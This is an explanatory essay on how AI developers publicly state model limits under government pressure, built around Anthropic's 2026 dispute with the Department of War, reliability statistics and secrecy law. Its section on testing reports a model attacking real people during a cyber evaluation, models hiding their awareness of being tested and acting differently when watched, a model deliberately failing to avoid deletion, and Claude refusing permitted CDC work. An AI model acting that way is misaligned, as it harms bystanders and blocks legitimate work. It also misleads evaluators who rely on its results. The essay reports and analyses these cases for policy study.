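# Stating the Limits of AI Systems Publicly Under Government Pressure

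## What a developer states when it states a limit

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about what those models cannot do and what customers may not do with them. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) all sell general-purpose models that attempt tasks customers describe in ordinary language, from writing a cover letter to summarizing intelligence reports. A product with so many possible uses has no natural limits, so the developer sets them. Governments now buy the same models for military and intelligence work, and some officials object when a supplier tells them what the limits are.

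One such objection became a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic refused to authorize the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, which excludes them from certain contracts. A federal appeals court in Washington named the refusal as the impetus for the designation, in an order reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A district court in California has since ruled for Anthropic and the Washington court for the Department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the Washington case as ongoing in November 2026.

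### Four kinds of limit

Public debate about such cases runs together four things that work differently.

A technical limit is a factual claim, which tests can support or refute, that a system cannot do a task safely or reliably enough. Developers usually record technical limits in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests, abilities, weaknesses and safeguards. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* gives an example from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026. When a prompt included an image, GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor at withholding forbidden output in all four categories that OpenAI tested: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic harms. OpenAI described the differences as minor and not statistically significant. A company planning a companion app could conclude from these results that the model may be a poor choice,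 but the entry doesn't prohibit that use. The company would also need to check the test method, because developers often run such tests offline on the model alone, without the other safeguards in a finished product.

A use restriction is a developer's rule forbidding customers from using its system in certain ways, whether or not the system is capable of them. A developer lists these rules in its usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits input to its products, including customers who use Claude through a cloud provider or reseller. Among other things, it prohibits software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement."

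A developer that sets a capability threshold makes a promise about its own conduct. It names a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and says it will add safeguards, delay or stop when a model reaches that level. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which California has required the largest developers to publish since January 2026. A red line is a developer's declared commitment not to trade away a particular threshold or use restriction.

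The fourth thing, a trained refusal, is a behavior. Developers train their models to decline some requests, but a given refusal may reflect neither company policy nor a lack of ability, though users may take it for either. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The refusals are therefore very unlikely to have reflected a lack of ability or a deliberate ban on disease control work. Government lawyers nonetheless cited the incident repeatedly in the litigation.

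### One sentence, three meanings

A developer might say, "our model must not run fully autonomous weapons." *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, defines such weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Even with this definition, the developer's sentence can mean three things.

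A stated limit may be technical. Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Trials could prove him wrong if a model picked out and engaged the right targets at an agreed error rate under conditions resembling combat. Testing the claim therefore requires a standard that specifies what or whom the model is compared with. It also requires access to both the model and realistic test conditions, which the Department has at least as much as the developer. The California district court found that cloud providers and the Department evaluate each new Claude model before operational use by giving it prompts that mimic real applications and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that work, and the public cannot run such tests. Amodei also allowed that fully autonomous weapons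 may one day prove critical to national defense, and he offered joint research to make the systems more reliable. If that research succeeded, his claim would become false without anyone having broken a promise.

Read as a use restriction, the sentence means that no customer may put the model in charge of such a weapon. The rule would apply even if the model scored perfectly on tests. Only a customer can break it, and the customer is also the party most likely to know of a breach. The same court described the restriction on the Department as purely contractual, with Anthropic having no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Department uses the model. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control pointed out in Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that software can generate long lists of targets for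 a human operator to approve. That falls outside the strict definition, even though the software has automated much of the targeting. A customer could therefore comply with the rule while doing much of what the public supposes it forbids.

A developer stating the limit as a capability threshold would commit to withholding its model if the model became able to select and engage targets without a human, until it had added safeguards. Anthropic did not argue this way in the dispute, but a developer could. The developer would break the commitment by releasing the model without those safeguards after its tests had shown the ability. Its own testers would know first, and outsiders would know only as much as the company published or let them examine. Greater capability weakens the technical limit but triggers the threshold.

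Real statements mix these meanings. Amodei's puts the finding about reliability beside the contractual exclusion of autonomous weapons, which leaves unclear whether the exclusion would lapse once the technology became reliable. It probably would, but only in part, since he also asked for oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on different grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values and worrying that AI does it well, by assembling scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. In private emails, though, Anthropic also gave the technical reason that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

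The difference between a claim about reliability and a rule matters because each calls for a different reply. The claim calls for evidence, while the rule raises the question of who gave a supplier the right to make it. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives in February 2026, he praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable. According to the court, he objected that no vendor should hold a veto. He was responding to the rule, and the finding about reliability went largely unanswered.

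### How a model reaches a government user

A developer rarely gives its model directly to the official who will use it. A cloud provider may host the model, and a prime contractor, which holds the main contract with an agency, may build it into a larger product. The agency then tests and approves the result for a network that matches the secrecy of its material. According to DW, US classification has three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Department also grades its computing environments by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, and levels 6 and 7 are classified networks.

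In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the defense contractor Palantir and cleared up to secret. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms, and it was those partners who agreed to the usage policy that governed the Department's work. The California district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is deployed, or read the Department's prompts. Anthropic also cannot update the model as a software company would, but has to train a replacement, which then goes through testing again.

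A developer at the end of this chain may have to ask how its own product is being used. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Scientific American reported that the question alone alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic disputes that it signaled disapproval.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which the model runs only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates, and not on "edge devices," hardware in the field where a model might steer a weapon. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the Department respects its red lines. If so, who could detect a breach depends as much on how the model is supplied as on how the rule is worded.

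DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as AI suppliers to the Defense Department's classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between workspaces. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks unaided). A technical limit measured on the commercial product may therefore be weak evidence of what the same model does inside a government network.

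### Why a government version carries different rules

Part of the reason is legal, since an intelligence agency may lawfully do things that a private customer may not. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities. *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives the examples of foreign intelligence analysis to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns and give early warning of military activity. By January 2026, the rules for the Department's partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection.

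The other part is practical. A model that refuses to work with classified documents is of little use to people who handle them all day, so Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less when given such material, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Secrecy also rules out the monitoring Anthropic does elsewhere. The two versions compare as follows.

| Layer of protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
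|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow human values and intentions, and to refuse some requests | Similar aims, with fewer refusals over classified material |
| Safeguards during use | Detect harmful activity and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Public, with a broad ban on weapons work | Contractual, with fewer restrictions, but always excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

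Amodei's statement lists operational planning among the Department's uses of Claude, but someone who read only the public policy, which also bans use for "battlefield management," would conclude that Anthropic keeps Claude out of war altogether. The rules that applied to the Department were in a different document from the published policy. On the classified side, the contract was Anthropic's only means of holding the Department to the two remaining exclusions.

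### The pressures on a developer, and the interests behind them

Money is the most obvious pressure. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic, valued at $380 billion the following February, could afford to lose that sum. A supply chain risk designation was a more serious threat. Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics* noted that it would require Pentagon contractors to certify that they did not use Claude, and business customers supplied roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

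Urgency leaves less time to find limits. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), Hegseth told his staff that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning imperfect success in training models to do what people intend. He ordered a schedule for putting the newest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

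Officials see a developer's limits differently when national security is involved. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in March 2026 that the supply chain risk had increased when the company insisted on terms that restricted the Department more than the law does. By that reasoning, a use restriction is a sign that the supplier is dangerous. Hegseth's strategy had already called for models without usage policy constraints on lawful military applications, and for every Department contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause, which rules out further limits from the developer.

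The public, however, has an interest in knowing. The people surveillance would cover, or a faulty weapon would hit, are not parties to the contract. Calling a use "lawful" does not settle the matter for them either. Amodei observed that agencies can now buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Citizens who dislike that can ask Congress to change the law, but only if they learn that the question has come up.

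Stating a limit can earn a developer a reputation for caution, and Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for its own public relations. That benefit does not make the stated limit false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence. A developer also has some reason to say less than it knows, because Business Law Today warns that plaintiffs can use an admitted weakness to show that a company knew of a risk before the harm occurred.

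The government's interest is in command and secrecy. Officials, unlike AI companies, answer to an elected president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* puts the case fairly: a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but it should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." A commander also cannot stop to negotiate individual uses with a supplier, and an enemy can read a published list of weaknesses. Amodei conceded much of the argument about command when he wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it may choose other contractors. The argument is a serious one against use restrictions, but it has little force against a technical limit, because a commander who is responsible for a weapon needs accurate warning of when it will fail.

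## Showing that a technical limit is real

A warning that a weapon will fail is useful to a commander only if it is specific enough to check. The claim that a model is "not reliable enough" is too vague. To make it testable, a developer has to define the task, report the model's error rate, state the highest error rate acceptable for the intended use, and describe the test conditions.

Nobody can score a task like "selecting targets" until someone has defined what the model sees, what answers it may give and which of them count as errors. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish overlooking an enemy truck from mistaking a school bus for one. Test conditions also matter, because a model that does well on clear daylight images may do badly in smoke or against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

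A developer and a general could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough for a particular use. A test can show that the model errs once in 1,000 decisions, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error, who bears them, and how often the people now doing the job make the same mistake.

### Three illustrations

An error rate that sounds tiny can be far too high when a system makes very many decisions. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

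In Illustration A, an agency uses a model to screen the records of an entire population of 260 million adults for 2,600 people who are planning an attack. The model catches 99% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 2,574 targets, misses 26, and also flags about 260,000 innocent people. Only about 1% of its flags are right, although a supplier could truthfully call the model 99.9% accurate. Catching every target would add only 26 correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

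Whether 1% is good enough depends on what happens after a person is flagged. If an analyst spends ten minutes checking each flag, the whole list takes about 44,000 hours, or a year's work for 22 people, which an intelligence agency could staff. If each flag leads to an arrest, the same model would be disastrous. Even with the ten-minute check, officials would look into the lives of 260,000 people who have done nothing wrong.

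In Illustration B, a model makes 1,000 decisions in a row. It makes each decision correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it makes no errors is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of no errors, the model could err only about once in 100,000 decisions.

Real errors are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and at 25% on every one of eight attempts. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model must have been solving some tasks nearly every time and failing others nearly every time. Errors can also make later errors in the same task more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened, though the error rate of a model that reasoned before answering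 stayed fairly steady. A weapon whose errors cluster would complete more flawless missions than the 37% suggests, but it would also fail repeatedly in some particular kind of situation, as would every other weapon running the same model.

In Illustration C, a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model errs less than once in 10,000 decisions. This takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, because if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at about that number. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Under Hegseth's plan to put the newest models into use within 30 days of release, the developer would have to run 1,000 trials a day for every task and set of conditions. A computer can run 1,000 prompts quickly, but no test range can stage 1,000 realistic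 engagements a day. The developer would also have to start the count again with each new model.

Showing that a model is *not* reliable enough takes far less work than showing that it is. A model that errs once in 100 decisions has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials, compared with only 3% for a model that just meets the 1-in-10,000 standard. A few hundred realistic trials can therefore provide good evidence that a model falls far short, while showing that it meets the standard would take tens of thousands. It is reasonable to expect some test results from a developer that says its model falls far short of a standard.

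### What Anthropic told the Department

From December 2025, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael discussed Anthropic's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance by email. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei explained that Anthropic's training and testing of Claude had led it to consider the model unsafe for both uses. Claude could not currently conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. In surveillance, there was a risk that Claude would collect more than its user intended, and Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." On January 15, 2026, Amodei set out the proposed guardrails in detail and wrote that they came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from doubts about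 the Department's expertise.

Very little published test evidence supported these reasons. Amodei's public statement gave a date and a definition of fully autonomous weapons, but no error rate, required standard or test conditions. The court's account of the emails mentions testing but reports no results. The January email may have contained more evidence, but only Anthropic's conclusion is public.

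Some evidence pointed the other way, but it was weak. Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over the restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. Those customers were using Claude for work that Anthropic's rules allowed, so their satisfaction doesn't show much about how well it would do the work the rules excluded.

Part of Anthropic's case was a value judgment. Of its two reasons for restricting surveillance, only the risk of collecting too much is technical. A tester could measure it by asking Claude about one person and counting how many other people's records it collected. The other reason, that the law has fallen behind, would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values." On weapons, the claim about Claude's ability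 is factual, but the weight Anthropic gave to a fatal mistake is a judgment about acceptable risk.

Michael's account of a December 4 meeting makes the technical claim even less clear. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, but permission wouldn't make the model more reliable. Anthropic may have meant that it would judge whether a particular use was within Claude's abilities, though an exception on those terms looks more like a rule than a measurement of what Claude can do.

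The Department also made technical claims without tests. Michael warned in the memorandum that Claude could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might hide biases or backdoors. Anthropic responded with evidence that a deployed model is static and cannot change on its own, and the court found that the Department had not rebutted it. The Department also did not explain in its record why its own testing before deployment would miss a hidden bias. Evidence could settle that dispute because the claim was specific. The court never tested Anthropic's claim about reliability in a comparable way because the legal questions did not depend on it.

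### What tests of reliability found in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of what AI agents can do, called the time horizon. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every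 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon is as likely to fail as to succeed at a task that takes a person 27 hours. Someone who needs better odds must give it much shorter tasks. METR's figures for GPT-5, released in 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% and applying its proportions to a model with a 27-hour horizon gives a rough idea of how short the tasks would have to be.

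| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (METR's estimate) | 27 hours (METR's estimate) |
| 80% | 25 minutes (METR's estimate) | About 5 hours (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) | About 6 minutes (extrapolated) |

The extrapolated figures are rough. One paper cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the way failures build up within a task barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability. Researchers disagree about how failures build up. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure per step grows as a task goes on, while a February 2026 blog post by Toby Ord argues that it declines. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also advises companies to measure reliability on their own tasks.

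Human time is also an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The six minutes in the table could therefore almost as easily be two or thirty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift even the 50% horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed.

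Agents do worse in everyday work than METR's figures might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked the research tasks that its staff handed to agents. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both rates had risen since March, from 23% and 13%, though OpenAI's staff had also changed what they delegated.

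Much of the gap between 27 hours and less than four probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work. At 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Those ratios compare the companies' internal data with horizons that others extrapolated from a separate benchmark index, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

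Models do even worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer is probably more like those tasks than like fixing a software bug.

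This evidence gives reason to doubt that a general-purpose model should make lethal decisions alone. It does not show how often Claude would choose the wrong target, because METR draws its time-horizon tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The court described how the Department and its cloud providers test Claude, but reported no results.

Some closer public evidence comes from offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's usage policy for the Department's partners allowed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cyber task when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes later replays of the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that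 the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. Any autonomous weapon would have to separate targets from bystanders, and Mythos 5 failed to do so in this incident, though the incident doesn't provide an error rate for military operations.

### When a model suspects a test

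Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a test. The more common worry is that models recognize real tests and behave differently in them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models don't always reveal such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that in earlier AISI tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

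A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the safety organization Apollo Research, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this awareness weakens evaluations as evidence. If a model completed thirty thousand trials without a failure but recognized every one as a trial, the results would be little evidence of how it would behave on a battlefield.

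Test awareness weakens a claim that a model is safe more than a claim that it is unreliable. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, users will probably meet more failures than testers see, so a limit based on the testers' results is cautious. The exception is a model that fails on purpose. IAPS describes one that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, and a developer who relied on that score would announce a limit that did not exist.

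A customer who wants a limit lifted could also argue that a bad test result doesn't count because the model thought the people involved weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even in that case. The July incident supports their recommendation, since the people were real and the model attacked anyway.

Test awareness probably affects tests of skill less than tests of conduct. A model that cannot tell two vehicles apart in smoke will fail whether or not it recognizes the test. Collecting only the requested records depends partly on conduct, so Anthropic's technical concern about surveillance is harder to test than its concern about weapons. Testers can make their trials more convincing by building them from records of real work, but for classified uses the Department holds those records and Anthropic cannot see them.

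### Whether the limit expires

A limit based on a model's unreliability ends when the model becomes reliable, and models are improving quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that guess much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. The November figure, measured on a harder set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her original guess. Since a specialist can change her mind that much within two months, a developer would be unwise to predict when a limit will lapse, but it can promise a date for the next test.

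Suppose a model's error rate is a hundred times too high for a certain use. On GPT-5's curve, each doubling of the time horizon cuts failures on short tasks by a little over 40%, so by a rough calculation a hundredfold cut would take about eight doublings, or nearly two and a half years at METR's current pace. Target selection may well improve more slowly than software work, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them. Even so, a limit that holds today could be out of date before a long defense contract ends.

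The objection is therefore right about the future, but it doesn't make the limit false now. Amodei accepted the point when he confined his claim to "today." The objection is stronger against the ban in the contract. If unreliability is the only reason for the ban, it should end once a model passes an agreed test, and a supplier that keeps it after that should give the customer another reason. Keeping the ban could lead to more deaths if the model had become more accurate than the soldiers it would replace.

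General progress is not enough to show that a specific limit is gone. Newer models sometimes do worse at particular things, as GPT-5.5 did with prompts containing images, so each new model needs its own test. Better models also don't weaken Anthropic's objection in principle to mass surveillance, since a model that made no false accusations would be more effective for watching everyone. A developer that objects on principle should say so separately, or its case will seem to fail when the error rate falls.

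A dated, revisable statement of a technical limit might read as follows. The model and the results are invented.

> As of December 1, 2026, our model wrongly marked a civilian vehicle as military in 14 of 1,000 trials (95% confidence interval: 0.8% to 2.3%). Trained operators made the same mistake in 4 of 1,000. We used daytime drone video without jamming, and the model decided without human help. We believe this use requires an error rate below 1 in 10,000, because the system would make thousands of such decisions a day. We will repeat the test for every new model, and by June 1, 2027 at the latest. If a model meets the standard in realistic conditions, we will withdraw this statement.

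The Department could repeat this test with its own video and operators. It could also accept the measurements but reject the standard, perhaps because it would settle for a model that did as well as its operators. The invented model fails that easier standard too, but a successor might match the operators years before it could complete 30,000 trials without a mistake. The two sides would then argue openly about how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

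## What secrecy rules and contracts stop a developer from saying

A developer that has measured how often its model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones may not be free to publish the result. US law does little to prevent publication if the developer ran the tests on public drone video at its own expense, but publishing the same number could be a crime if the Department of War supplied the video from a classified program. Whether a developer can publish a fact depends largely on where the fact came from and what a reader could do with it, so the developer has to sort its facts on that basis before drafting a statement.

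### Four questions to ask of each fact

The people drafting the statement can ask whether each fact is classified, confidential under a contract, dangerous to publish in detail, or merely awkward for someone. They should ask all four questions about every fact, since an awkward fact may also be classified.

| Question | Rule if the answer is yes | Example | What the developer can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
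| Is it classified? | Cleared staff and contractors need the government's permission to disclose it, even after a leak | Whether a model helped to plan a particular raid | Its general rules for military use, and results of its own tests on its own data |
| Is it confidential under a contract? | The developer needs the other party's consent, or risks damages and the loss of the contract | Terms negotiated with a defense contractor | Its public usage policy, and anything the contract does not cover |
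| Is the detail dangerous in itself? | The developer usually has to judge for itself, and a court will forbid publication only in extreme cases | Prompts that lead a model to design a virus | That the model has the ability, how serious it is, and which safeguards apply |
| Is it merely awkward? | No secrecy rule applies | A customer asked for weaker safeguards | All of it, if the other three answers are no |

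Developers can best decide what they may disclose by going sentence by sentence. A single test report may contain frames of classified video, the name of a customer who asked for confidentiality, and an error rate from the developer's own trials. Treating the report as one item means either withholding the error rate or leaking the video. The state and EU laws that require developers to publish safety documents have their own redaction rules.

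### Classified facts

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. They must also be able to explain how its release would damage national security. Subjects they may classify include military plans, intelligence methods, cryptology and the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. An official could easily count a targeting system's failure in smoke as such a weakness.

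A developer's tests of its own model on its own data normally fall outside the order, because the government neither produced nor commissioned them. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret no matter who works it out.

A company that takes on classified work accepts further limits on what it can say. Employees who receive clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and they may not confirm a secret even after a newspaper has printed it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he published without the agency's review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. The company also needs approval to release even unclassified information about a classified contract. People who disclose secrets can go to prison, even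 if they never held a clearance when the secrets concern codes or intercepted communications.

The same executive order bars officials from classifying a fact to conceal a crime or to spare an agency embarrassment. Cleared employees may challenge a classification they think improper, but they may not settle the matter themselves by publishing. (Employees who report wrongdoing in secret have separate channels.)

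A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping its unclassified tests separate from classified work from the start, using its own data and uncleared staff. It can then publish those results and add that it cannot discuss how the model performs on government networks. Anthropic may have had little to add about those networks anyway, since the Department and its cloud providers tested Claude there without the company.

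### Promises of confidentiality

A developer may have promised to keep even unclassified information confidential. A standard clause in defense contracts requires a contractor to get the contracting officer's written approval before releasing unclassified information about the contract, unless the information is already public or comes from fundamental research. The prototype agreements that the Department signed with several AI companies in 2025 fall outside the regulations that supply this clause, so their confidentiality terms depend on what the parties negotiated. When an agency gets a model through a cloud provider or a prime contractor, the developer may also have a duty of confidentiality to that company.

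These terms evidently leave room for public argument. OpenAI published an account of its agreement with the Department, and Amodei announced in public what the Department had asked Anthropic to accept. A developer that wants to be sure of the same freedom should ask for it before signing, when refusing the work is still easy. An invented clause might read:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents the developer from publishing its general usage policy, the results of tests it ran on its own data, or the fact that it has refused, suspended or ended work under this agreement.

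An agency would have some reason to resist the last item, because news of a sudden suspension could reveal that an operation was under way. They could agree to delay disclosure by, say, 60 days. Without a clause permitting disclosure, a developer that discovers a problem during a contract may have to either stay silent or breach the contract. Courts are also much more willing to enforce a company's promise of silence than to impose silence on someone who never agreed to it.

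### Orders against publication

If a developer finds, without government help, prompts that lead its model to design a more infectious virus, and no contract forbids publishing them, US law probably wouldn't either unless the developer meant to help someone commit a crime. Restraint therefore has to come mainly from the developer. It can report that the model reached a biological capability threshold, describe the kind of test and name the safeguards, while giving the prompts only to people who need them to fix the problem.

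The government could ask a court to forbid publication, but judges very rarely agree. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused, 6–3, to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country or its people, and lawyers often treat his opinion as the test.

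The best-known order that a judge did grant concerned the hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Morland had worked this out largely from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and he saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. His order lasted about six months. Then a newspaper printed similar information from someone else, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article.

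No appeals court ever ruled on Warren's order, which relied on the Atomic Energy Act. That act expressly lets the government seek such orders, but no comparable statute covers AI findings in general. A judge might still block publication of a working recipe for a pandemic virus, but almost certainly would not block an error rate for vehicle recognition or a sentence in a usage policy. A developer that defeats a request for such an order can still face punishment after it speaks, which raises separate legal questions.

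### Whether a developer could count the government's requests

Some government demands come with a ban on disclosing them. The FBI can use a national security letter to obtain certain customer records without a judge's approval, and can forbid the recipient from disclosing the letter. Twitter wanted to publish exactly how many of these letters and foreign intelligence surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in free speech law, and still ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact numbers could help adversaries work out which platforms the government was watching and when that changed. Companies may instead report in bands, such as 0 to 499. Because the lowest band starts at zero, a company that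 uses it can't say that it received no orders.

A request to loosen an AI model's safeguards is legally different. A customer who asks for a model without a certain restriction is negotiating, and no general US law forbids the supplier from mentioning it. So a developer could probably publish a count of such requests if they were unclassified and its contracts allowed it. The government's best response would be to classify the count, arguing that a burst of requests about, for example, intercepted phone calls would hint at a new operation. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would then favor the government. Publishing the count as a range, after a six-month delay, would weaken the argument for classifying it.

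A bare total would mislead, however. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with Claude's refusals, its request for help would have added one to the count, as would a demand to permit mass surveillance. A more useful entry, again invented, would separate them:

> From January to June 2027, US government customers asked us in writing 20 to 29 times to reduce refusals in permitted work, and we agreed in most cases. They asked us 0 to 9 times to lift a use restriction. We agreed to none of these requests.

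### The British notice to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company needs a minister's permission even to reveal that the notice exists. Apple therefore could not confirm a February 2025 report in *The Washington Post* that Britain had served it with such a notice to demand access to encrypted cloud backups that Apple itself could not read.

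Apple could still change its product openly. Two weeks later it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, the feature that encrypted those backups, to new users in Britain. It said it had never built a back door into its products and never would. British customers learned they had lost a protection, but Apple could not tell them why. In April the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance refused the government's request to keep the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but declined to say whether the press reports were accurate.

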